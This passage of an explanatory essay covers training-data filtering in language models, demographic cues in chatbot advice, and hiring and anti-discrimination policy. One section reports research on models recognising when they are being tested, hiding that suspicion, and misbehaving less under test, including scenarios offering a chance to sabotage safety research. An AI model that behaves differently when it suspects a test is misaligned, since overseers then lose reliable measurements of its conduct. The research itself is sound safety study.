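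The gap also persisted through further training on unrelated text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much training on the missing subject as models that had learned the subject before developers tried to suppress it. They could still use the knowledge if the question came with a passage containing the answer.

In the test that O'Brien and colleagues used, an answer's length was a proxy for its correctness. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice version, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore made one version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

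The two experiments differ mainly in how much the remaining text implies about the withheld facts. A city can be located from its distances to other cities, but textbook biology doesn't reveal what a particular laboratory found, and old newspapers don't reveal what happened later. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), models trained only on historical text become worse at predicting descriptions of events from around their cutoff dates onwards. Telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date is no substitute for such training, because *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this doesn't reliably remove what the model learned about later years.

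Chess lies between these cases. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models only on games in which nobody gives check. When these models then faced a check, the legal reply they rated most likely matched the player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. Another model read games that included checks but was not trained to predict the replies to them. It worked out which legal replies were good but not that the rules required one, and it put about half its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check.

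Some of this knowledge came from positions where the king was not in check but would be exposed if a piece moved. When Marosi and Antal also stopped training models on those positions, the estimated contribution of the remaining games fell by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they removed positions at random.

Filters can miss proxies like these. *ViroBench* (2026) reports that a model of genetic sequences was good at classifying viruses even though its training data contained no viral sequences, possibly because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of viruses. For ordinary text, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) suggests that deleting the sentences that state a fact may not be enough, because a model may also learn the fact from documents that mention its two halves in separate sentences.

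### Larger gaps that are easier to fill

Filtering training data sets larger models back more than smaller ones, even though we might expect larger models to be better at filling gaps. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text token by token from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text could match the filtered one on medical writing with 1/7,000 of the computing. The gap was smaller for smaller models. It also shrank, to about 1/30 of the computing, when they removed whole medical documents instead, which leaves medical phrases in other documents.

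Marosi and Antal's formula for chess helps to explain why the gap grows. Let *f* be the share of a skill's examples that the developer keeps, and *τ* the contribution of all the other training text, where the full set of examples contributes 1. Compared with a model that had every example, the filtered model's odds of getting the skill right are multiplied by

(*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

As the chess models improved in general, *τ* fell from about 0.155 to about 0.0145. The table shows what the formula then gives.

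| Share of examples kept | Odds in the weaker model | Odds in the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| One in ten | 22% | 11% |
| None | 13% | 1.4% |

The stronger model loses more because, at its level, other text is a poorer substitute for the examples. The formula also implies that a filter that misses some examples loses more of its effect on a stronger model. Letting through one example in ten raises the weaker model's odds by about two-thirds, but the stronger model's about eightfold. The formula predicted the results well for chess and country capitals, and less well for other skills.

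Although the gap grows, the missing knowledge becomes quicker to learn. Marosi and Antal taught either the true capitals or a scrambled list to a model with 7 billion parameters that had not been trained to name capitals. It needed 12 times as much data for the scrambled list as for the true one, whereas a new model needed only 1.3 times as much. The first model must therefore have already learned a lot that fitted the true answers, presumably from other text about the countries and cities. The text it read also still included the capitals, which may have helped.

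A filter is therefore weak protection once someone has the missing data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As in the medical experiment, the larger models lost more performance. But restoring it cost at most about $80 in computing, and the researchers calculate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable text were available.

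Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of the original training data to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. They studied different kinds of model, and Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of training, so either difference may explain the conflicting results.

Developers' filters may be much less targeted than the ones in these experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual material and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to specific harms for future work.

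### Facts about the user

People who ask a model for advice often don't mention their race or sex, but their name, wording or earlier messages may suggest it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such cues have the same effect as stating race or sex directly. They asked three models whether to see a doctor, whether some treatment was illegal and what salary to request, in cases where the right answer didn't depend on race or sex.

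The researchers used four cues to signal that a user was black: a note saying so, a first name, an earlier conversation with a black user, and a version of the question in African American English. For each cue, they measured how much the answers changed from those given to the question without any cue. The table shows how similar these changes were between cues, where 1 would mean that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern.

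| Cues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Name and stated race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversation and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The kind of cue affected the answers more than the race it suggested. Black and white users got very similar patterns of answers when the same kind of cue signalled their race (0.98), while users of the same race got less similar patterns when the kinds of cue differed (0.66). Which race or sex did better also depended on the cue. An auditor who used only one cue would disagree with the majority of cues 32% of the time about race and 23% of the time about sex.

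Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-5.2 identified black users 99% of the time when a note stated their race. It identified them 9% to 36% of the time from names, about 10% from dialect, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. These three rates are far lower than those in the Singapore résumé experiment, which used stereotypical cues.

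When the question contained no cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", but Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, two small open-weight models, guessed that nearly every user was white. That is the best single guess if most users are white, but it is wrong about everyone else. An employer who can't see a criminal record also relies on a default assumption.

Some answers varied with these guesses. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by about $1,240 depending on which race it guessed. It differed by only about $240 depending on which race the researchers had signalled, and that difference could be chance. Its health and legal advice showed no link to its guesses. The salary result is only a correlation, so something else in the prompts may have affected both the guess and the advice.

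OLMo 2 never inferred that a user who wrote in African American English was black, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other two models. An employer who reacts to a proxy is normally guessing at something behind it, but OLMo 2 seems to have reacted to the wording itself. Stopping a model that reacts this way from inferring race would not help users who write in the dialect. Wu and Xiao's models similarly reacted to rising scales without needing to infer anyone's group.

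### Whether the conversation is a test

Testers don't tell a model that it is taking a test, because it might then behave differently. Researchers who send out fictitious job applications also depend on secrecy, since an employer who spotted one might take care to treat the applicants equally.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best result among their nine models was an AUC of 83%, where guessing would give 50%. On transcripts of a model carrying out tasks instead of just chatting, the best result was 95%.

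Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 new transcripts. The results ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. We can't compare these figures directly with the 2025 ones because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

The choice of transcripts matters because models judge partly by writing style. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, all the conversations were real, but every model rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as looking more like real use than those with any other model. Which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings.

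More realistic tests are much harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute simulated tasks from records of staff using a coding assistant. Asked which of two transcripts was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models were better at recognising simulations that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

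A high-stakes task can itself be a proxy for a test. Companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that testers worry about, so a model given one has good reason to suspect that it is being tested. Employers make a similar guess about an applicant's hidden record, but the model's guess is usually right.

Models don't always mention suspicions that they are being tested. Across the institute's research scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* turn a model's internal activity into English. On a test of destructive actions, they showed signs of suspicion in 16% of cases, though Claude never mentioned any. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports rates of 26% on a well-known coding benchmark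 and under 1% in real conversations, but adds that Anthropic's paper acknowledges structural problems with the method.

Some evidence suggests that these suspicions change behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. In these experiments, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting reasoning about tests reduced it. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model mentions tests significantly more than its predecessors did, but the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

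Training may give a model an incentive to guess correctly, much like an employer's. If a developer rewards good scores, a model that recognises what a test measures will tend to earn more reward. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's mentions of testing rose from 20% to 80% during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Some testers have stopped relying on their results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. For the same reason, Anthropic decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of extreme scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

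When a model recognises tests, the results can understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the cases it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of them. They could recover the 10% figure by dividing 2% by the 20% of tests the model didn't recognise, but they would need to know that percentage, and counting the tests in which the model voices suspicion would miss any it recognised without saying so. If the model recognises every test, the testers will see no misbehaviour, the same result they would get from a model that never misbehaves.

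Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, since a model that thinks a scenario is simulated may misbehave because it expects nobody to get hurt. Testers therefore can't treat a measured rate of misbehavior as either a minimum or a maximum.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that this result is harder to interpret if a model recognizes that it is being tested. They point out that such recognition matters less when the task itself arouses the suspicion and also occurs in real use. The model would be just as suspicious there, and would probably behave as it did in the test.

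## What can be done besides hiding information?

Ban the box withholds applicants' criminal records from employers but doesn't change why employers want them. Other policies weaken those reasons by giving employers better evidence about each applicant or by reducing what employers lose from a bad hire. Still others limit what employers may do with the information they have.

### Better information about individuals

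Phelps's employer pulled its estimates towards each group's average because it could see who belonged to which group. Claire Lazar Reich shows in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* that the same thing can happen when the decision maker can't see group membership.

Suppose a lender sees only applicants' incomes. In both group A and group B, 80% of applicants with high incomes would repay a loan, compared with 40% of those with low incomes. But 75 of the 100 applicants from B have high incomes, compared with 25 of the 100 from A. If the lender accepts only people with high incomes, it lends to 60 of the 70 people in B who would repay, but to only 20 of the 50 in A. An applicant from A who would repay is therefore less than half as likely to get a loan as one from B, even though the lender doesn't know anyone's group.

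Reich proves that a decision maker facing uncertainty can give qualified people from both groups an equal chance in only two ways. It can accept more people from the lower-average group than that group's share of qualified people would suggest, or it can predict that group's outcomes more accurately. Affirmative action does the first, usually with a lower cut-off. Affirmative information means collecting more data about people in that group, so that the decision maker can predict their outcomes better and find the qualified candidates it is missing.

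In the example, suppose that rent records pick out 80% of the low-income applicants who would repay, along with 13% of those who wouldn't.

| What the lender checks | Good borrowers in A who get loans | Good borrowers in B who get loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 40% | 86% | 20 of 100 loans |
| Also rent records for low-income applicants in A | 88% | 86% | 26 of 130 loans |
| Also rent records for all low-income applicants | 88% | 97% | 28 of 140 loans |

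Checking rent records only in group A closes the gap, but the lender has to know who is in A and treat them differently, which may be illegal if A is a racial group. Checking everyone's records avoids that problem and still cuts the gap from 46 points to 9. A fifth of the loans default in all three cases, so the lender doesn't have to accept a higher default rate.

Reich simulated the policy with a national household survey, counting people as creditworthy if they had paid their rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014. A basic model that used only assets, debt and income missed more of the creditworthy people who had not studied beyond high school than of those who had. Affirmative action raised their chances of a loan but lowered everyone else's. Giving the model many more facts about the less educated group usually raised their chances further, left the other group's almost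 unchanged, and increased the lender's profit.

The profit figures leave out the cost of collecting the data. The extra facts included food security and participation in social programmes, which many borrowers would rather not tell a lender about. The survey recorded everyone's payments, but a real lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The method also helps less when the cut-off is well below average, because an uncertain lender then accepts most people anyway.

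Reich presents affirmative information as an alternative to affirmative action, which has lost much of its legal support. In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its decades-old guidance on employers' voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

For someone with a criminal record, the extra information could be a reference or a certificate of good work. There is little direct evidence on certificates. *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record* (Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman, 2022) cites a survey in which 107 businesses said they were more willing to hire people with records who had a certificate of their work history, though a survey answer doesn't commit an employer to hiring anyone. The paper also cites an experiment on the online platform oDesk, in which giving inexperienced workers one job and a positive review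 substantially raised their later employment and pay.

Better information may also reduce employers' interest in race and sex. Liu (2024), in *From Information Restrictions to Employer Accountability*, gave people with hiring experience a budget to buy facts about candidates. Participants paid to learn candidates' age, race and sex because they believed these would help them find the most productive worker. In a second study, where participants could buy information about performance instead, they no longer sought facts about age, race and sex. Liu calls this evidence exploratory and doesn't think more information is enough. New facts give employers new grounds for discrimination, and scores on job tests may correlate with race or sex.

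### Lowering the cost of a bad hire

Without the box, the strict firm in the first invented example refused to interview anyone from group A. If an insurer covered a little over a quarter of the firm's loss from interviewing someone with a record, the firm would interview everyone in that group. Insurance could therefore protect people without records from the firm's guesses, as well as help people with records.

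Cullen and colleagues worked with an American staffing platform for short, entry-level jobs to measure how such incentives affect employers' willingness to take people with records. The platform offers each job to every worker who meets the business's conditions, and the first to accept gets it. A manager who agrees to include people with records is therefore offering them work, not just an interview.

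In March and April 2020, the platform asked 1,095 managers at 913 businesses about a series of possible policies. It told them that their answers could affect who could take the jobs they offered, so a manager who said yes just to look generous might have to accept the result.

| Condition | Managers willing to take people with records |
|---|---|
| No incentive | 39% |
| Platform pays the whole wage | 54% |
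| Insurance for damage up to $5,000 | 51% |
| Worker has done one job with good reviews | 50% |
| Worker has had no arrest or conviction for a year | 60% |
| No incentive, but the job is hard to fill | 68% |

Nearly half the managers refused even when the labour was free. Insurance worked almost as well as paying the whole wage, and raising the cover from $5,000 to $5 million added only about 4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers seem to have worried more about petty theft than about rare, violent incidents.

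Insurance looks much cheaper than a subsidy, but only if employers overestimate the risk or strongly dislike it. Cullen and colleagues calculate that managers valued the $5,000 cover about as much as an 80% subsidy, or $96 for an eight-hour day. A business that simply weighed costs and benefits would value the cover that highly if it expected a $5,000 loss about once every 52 working days. Their cost estimate assumes a loss only once every 200 to 1,000 days, so the insurance would cost $5 to $25 a day. If losses were as frequent as the managers' valuation implies, the insurance would cost about as much as the subsidy.

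Managers were too pessimistic about how well people with records work. The platform let new workers start while it waited for their background checks, so about 5% of those with records completed a first job before the platform removed them. They earned five stars on 87% of these jobs, compared with 86% for other workers, and 3% of their jobs ended in a low rating or a no-show, compared with 5%. On average, managers guessed 12 percentage points too low for five-star ratings and 14 percentage points too high for low ratings and no-shows.

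Telling managers the true share of five-star ratings made them about 6 points more willing to take people with records, at almost no cost, but telling them the true share of low ratings and no-shows had no significant effect. The ratings cover only first jobs, and workers may behave differently over a longer period. Publishing such figures would also make managers less willing to take people with records in any workplace where those people did worse than managers expected.

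Checking only the past year's record, a form of coarsening, had a larger effect than insurance, but it doesn't help someone with a recent arrest. If employers require a good review, someone has to give the worker a first job without one. On the platform, the 39% of managers who were already willing could do this, and every other business would see the rating, but most employers have no such shared system.

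After adjusting for the number of policies tested, the results for $5,000 of insurance and for one earlier job fall just short of the usual standard of significance. The experiment measured managers' willingness to hire, not how many more people found work, and it didn't test whether insured employers would stop using race as a proxy. In response to the results, the platform began offering businesses insurance of up to $1 million, and by August 2021 the study and the new policy had opened more than 12,000 jobs to people with records.

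The federal government already offers employers similar help, including a bond that covers up to $5,000 of losses. Cullen and colleagues report that the bond covered only 1,068 people in a year, perhaps because employers don't know about it or find it hard to use. The government also offers tax credits worth 25% to 40% of wages. Based on the platform's figures, a subsidy of that size would persuade few extra employers.

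### Scoring on stated criteria

Redaction and self-blinding are meant to remove whatever a decision maker shouldn't use. Isley and colleagues instead built a rubric for a master's programme that gives a model only what admissions staff have said should count. Of its 396 measures, 335 concern academic performance, 39 the letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 the applicant's work history.

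Models that used the rubric admitted more women and better-qualified classes, and they were also less affected by prejudice in their training scores. When the researchers added prejudice to the scores, models that used embeddings of the full text predicted the altered scores better, while models that used only the rubric predicted the original ones better. Adding the embeddings to the rubric also made predictions of the original scores worse.

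Isley and colleagues explain this by assuming that officers judge applicants almost entirely on things the rubric records. The rest of the text then adds nothing to a model's prediction of an officer's real opinion, but it can help the model infer an applicant's sex and so copy the prejudice. The same reasoning explains why removing the neighbourhood from the inputs of a model trained on arrests can make it better at predicting crime.

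The test favoured the rubric, because staff at the same programme helped choose its measures and produced the scores that the researchers treated as correct. An applicant's apparent sex had no effect on the rubric models, which is unsurprising, since changing "he" to "she" doesn't alter a calculus grade. The share of women admitted stayed fairly stable even when the researchers added a lot of prejudice, which is better evidence of fairness.

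A rubric takes a lot of work. To develop one, the researchers observed the evaluation process, took part in committee discussions, and reviewed cases where staff and the software disagreed. An employer that can't say what makes someone good at a job will struggle to write a rubric. Like blinding, a rubric gives no way to correct for a biased test.

Another method is to remove everything in an application that correlates with sex. Isley and colleagues object that if this worked perfectly, the programme would have to admit men and women in the same proportions as they applied, even if one group was better qualified. They add that it might be illegal. A rubric lets the proportions differ when the groups differ on the stated criteria.

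### Rules about asking, using and results

Ban the box forbids employers to ask about a fact. The law can instead let them know the fact but forbid them to act on it, as American employment law does with race. Liability for disparate impact doesn't depend on what an employer knew or intended. If a practice excludes one group more than another, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Liu traces this rule to a 1971 Supreme Court case about general intelligence tests, and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991.

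The table shows how each kind of rule would treat three employers who want to avoid people with records, assuming their practices exclude more black applicants than white ones.

| Employer | Ban on asking about records | Ban on using race | Disparate-impact liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about records and rejects anyone who has one | Illegal | Legal | Employer must justify the practice |
| Doesn't ask, but guesses from race | Legal | Illegal, but hard to prove | Unequal results may expose it |
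| Doesn't ask, but rejects people with gaps in their work history | Legal | Legal, unless the aim is to exclude a race | Employer must justify the practice |

A ban on asking is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can read an application form. A ban on using race prohibits the harmful guess directly, but an investigator has to find out why the employer rejected someone. Disparate-impact liability needs no proof of motive, so it can also cover software that has picked up a proxy nobody intended. Its critics say employers will hire to racial targets to avoid lawsuits.

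### The American retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has sided with the critics. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, an executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that rest on disparate impact. That December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The department argued in the Federal Register (2025) that Congress had prohibited only intentional discrimination.

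The Department of Transportation made the same change, and the Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they effectively force companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

Ashworth (2025) reports in *DOJ Removes Title VI’s Disparate Impact Liability* that Attorney General Pamela Bondi defended the December rule by saying disparate-impact liability had undermined equal treatment under the law. Willett is more critical in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI*, and says the rule departs from how the department and the courts had historically read the law. Willett also notes that the department issued the rule without the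 usual public comment period, despite its sweeping effects.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines under Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, were unconstitutional, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). The office reads disparate-impact liability as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that background checks and aptitude tests are related to the job. The employer in the table who rejects everyone with a record would therefore have little to justify.

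Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's guidelines went to the White House for review in October 2026. Workers can still sue, because the opinion doesn't bind the courts, and neither the opinion nor withdrawing the guidelines repeals the 1991 statute. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) likewise reminds employers that federal, state and local hiring laws still matter after the EEOC dropped its advice on criminal records.

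Some states and cities regulate bias in automated hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. An audit can reveal unequal results before anyone sues, but it can't show by itself whether those results reflect real differences in qualifications. A ban on postcodes is simple to follow, but software that processes whole résumés can still use many other proxies.

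### When is a proxy illegal?

While the Justice Department was retreating from disparate impact, it also became stricter about deliberate proxies. In July 2025 it issued guidance on discrimination for organisations that receive federal money. The guidance, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation intentionally uses it as a substitute for race or sex. This includes choosing a criterion because it correlates with a protected attribute, or adopting one to help or harm a group.

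Littler reports that one of the guidance's examples is a university that asks job applicants to demonstrate "cultural competence" as a way of judging their race or ethnicity. According to Higher Ed Dive, the guidance instead recommends criteria such as academic merit or financial hardship, applied without demographic goals.

Without this rule, organisations could evade a ban on using race by using a substitute, as lenders did when they used location to avoid black neighbourhoods. But under the rule, the same criterion can be legal or illegal depending on the motive. Suppose two colleges give scholarships to poor students, one to reduce poverty and the other to admit more black students. They may choose the same people, but only the second has used an unlawful proxy. A cautious college might drop the scholarships because it can't prove its motive.

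Pillsbury also sees a tension between the guidance, which recommended that organisations evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, and the December rule, which removed liability for impact alone. The two are compatible if unequal results serve only as a reason to look for intent. But an organisation that studies those results and then changes its criteria to even out the results may create evidence of an unlawful motive.

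A test of intent also works poorly for software, because a model can rely heavily on proxies even if its developer didn't intend it to. A developer who picks features because they raise one racial group's scores has acted intentionally, even if the effect is smaller. Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses race in training to keep other features from acting as proxies, is harder to classify.

### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

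European law gives developers more explicit permission to use sensitive data to correct bias. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. It also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

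One option is to collect sensitive information without using it to judge applicants. The provider of a hiring model could record people's ethnicity to test the model or adjust its weights, while the version employers use ranks applicants without it. Supporters can point out that auditors who lack this information have to guess people's race from surnames and addresses, which leads to errors. The objection is that a database of people's ethnicity can leak or be used for other purposes, and a promise to delete it protects people only if the provider keeps that promise.

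Applicants also may not supply the data, even when processing it is permitted. The Act doesn't specify how much checking is enough, either. Ceccon and colleagues complain that it doesn't define a practical method for detecting and reducing bias, which exposes developers to legal uncertainty.
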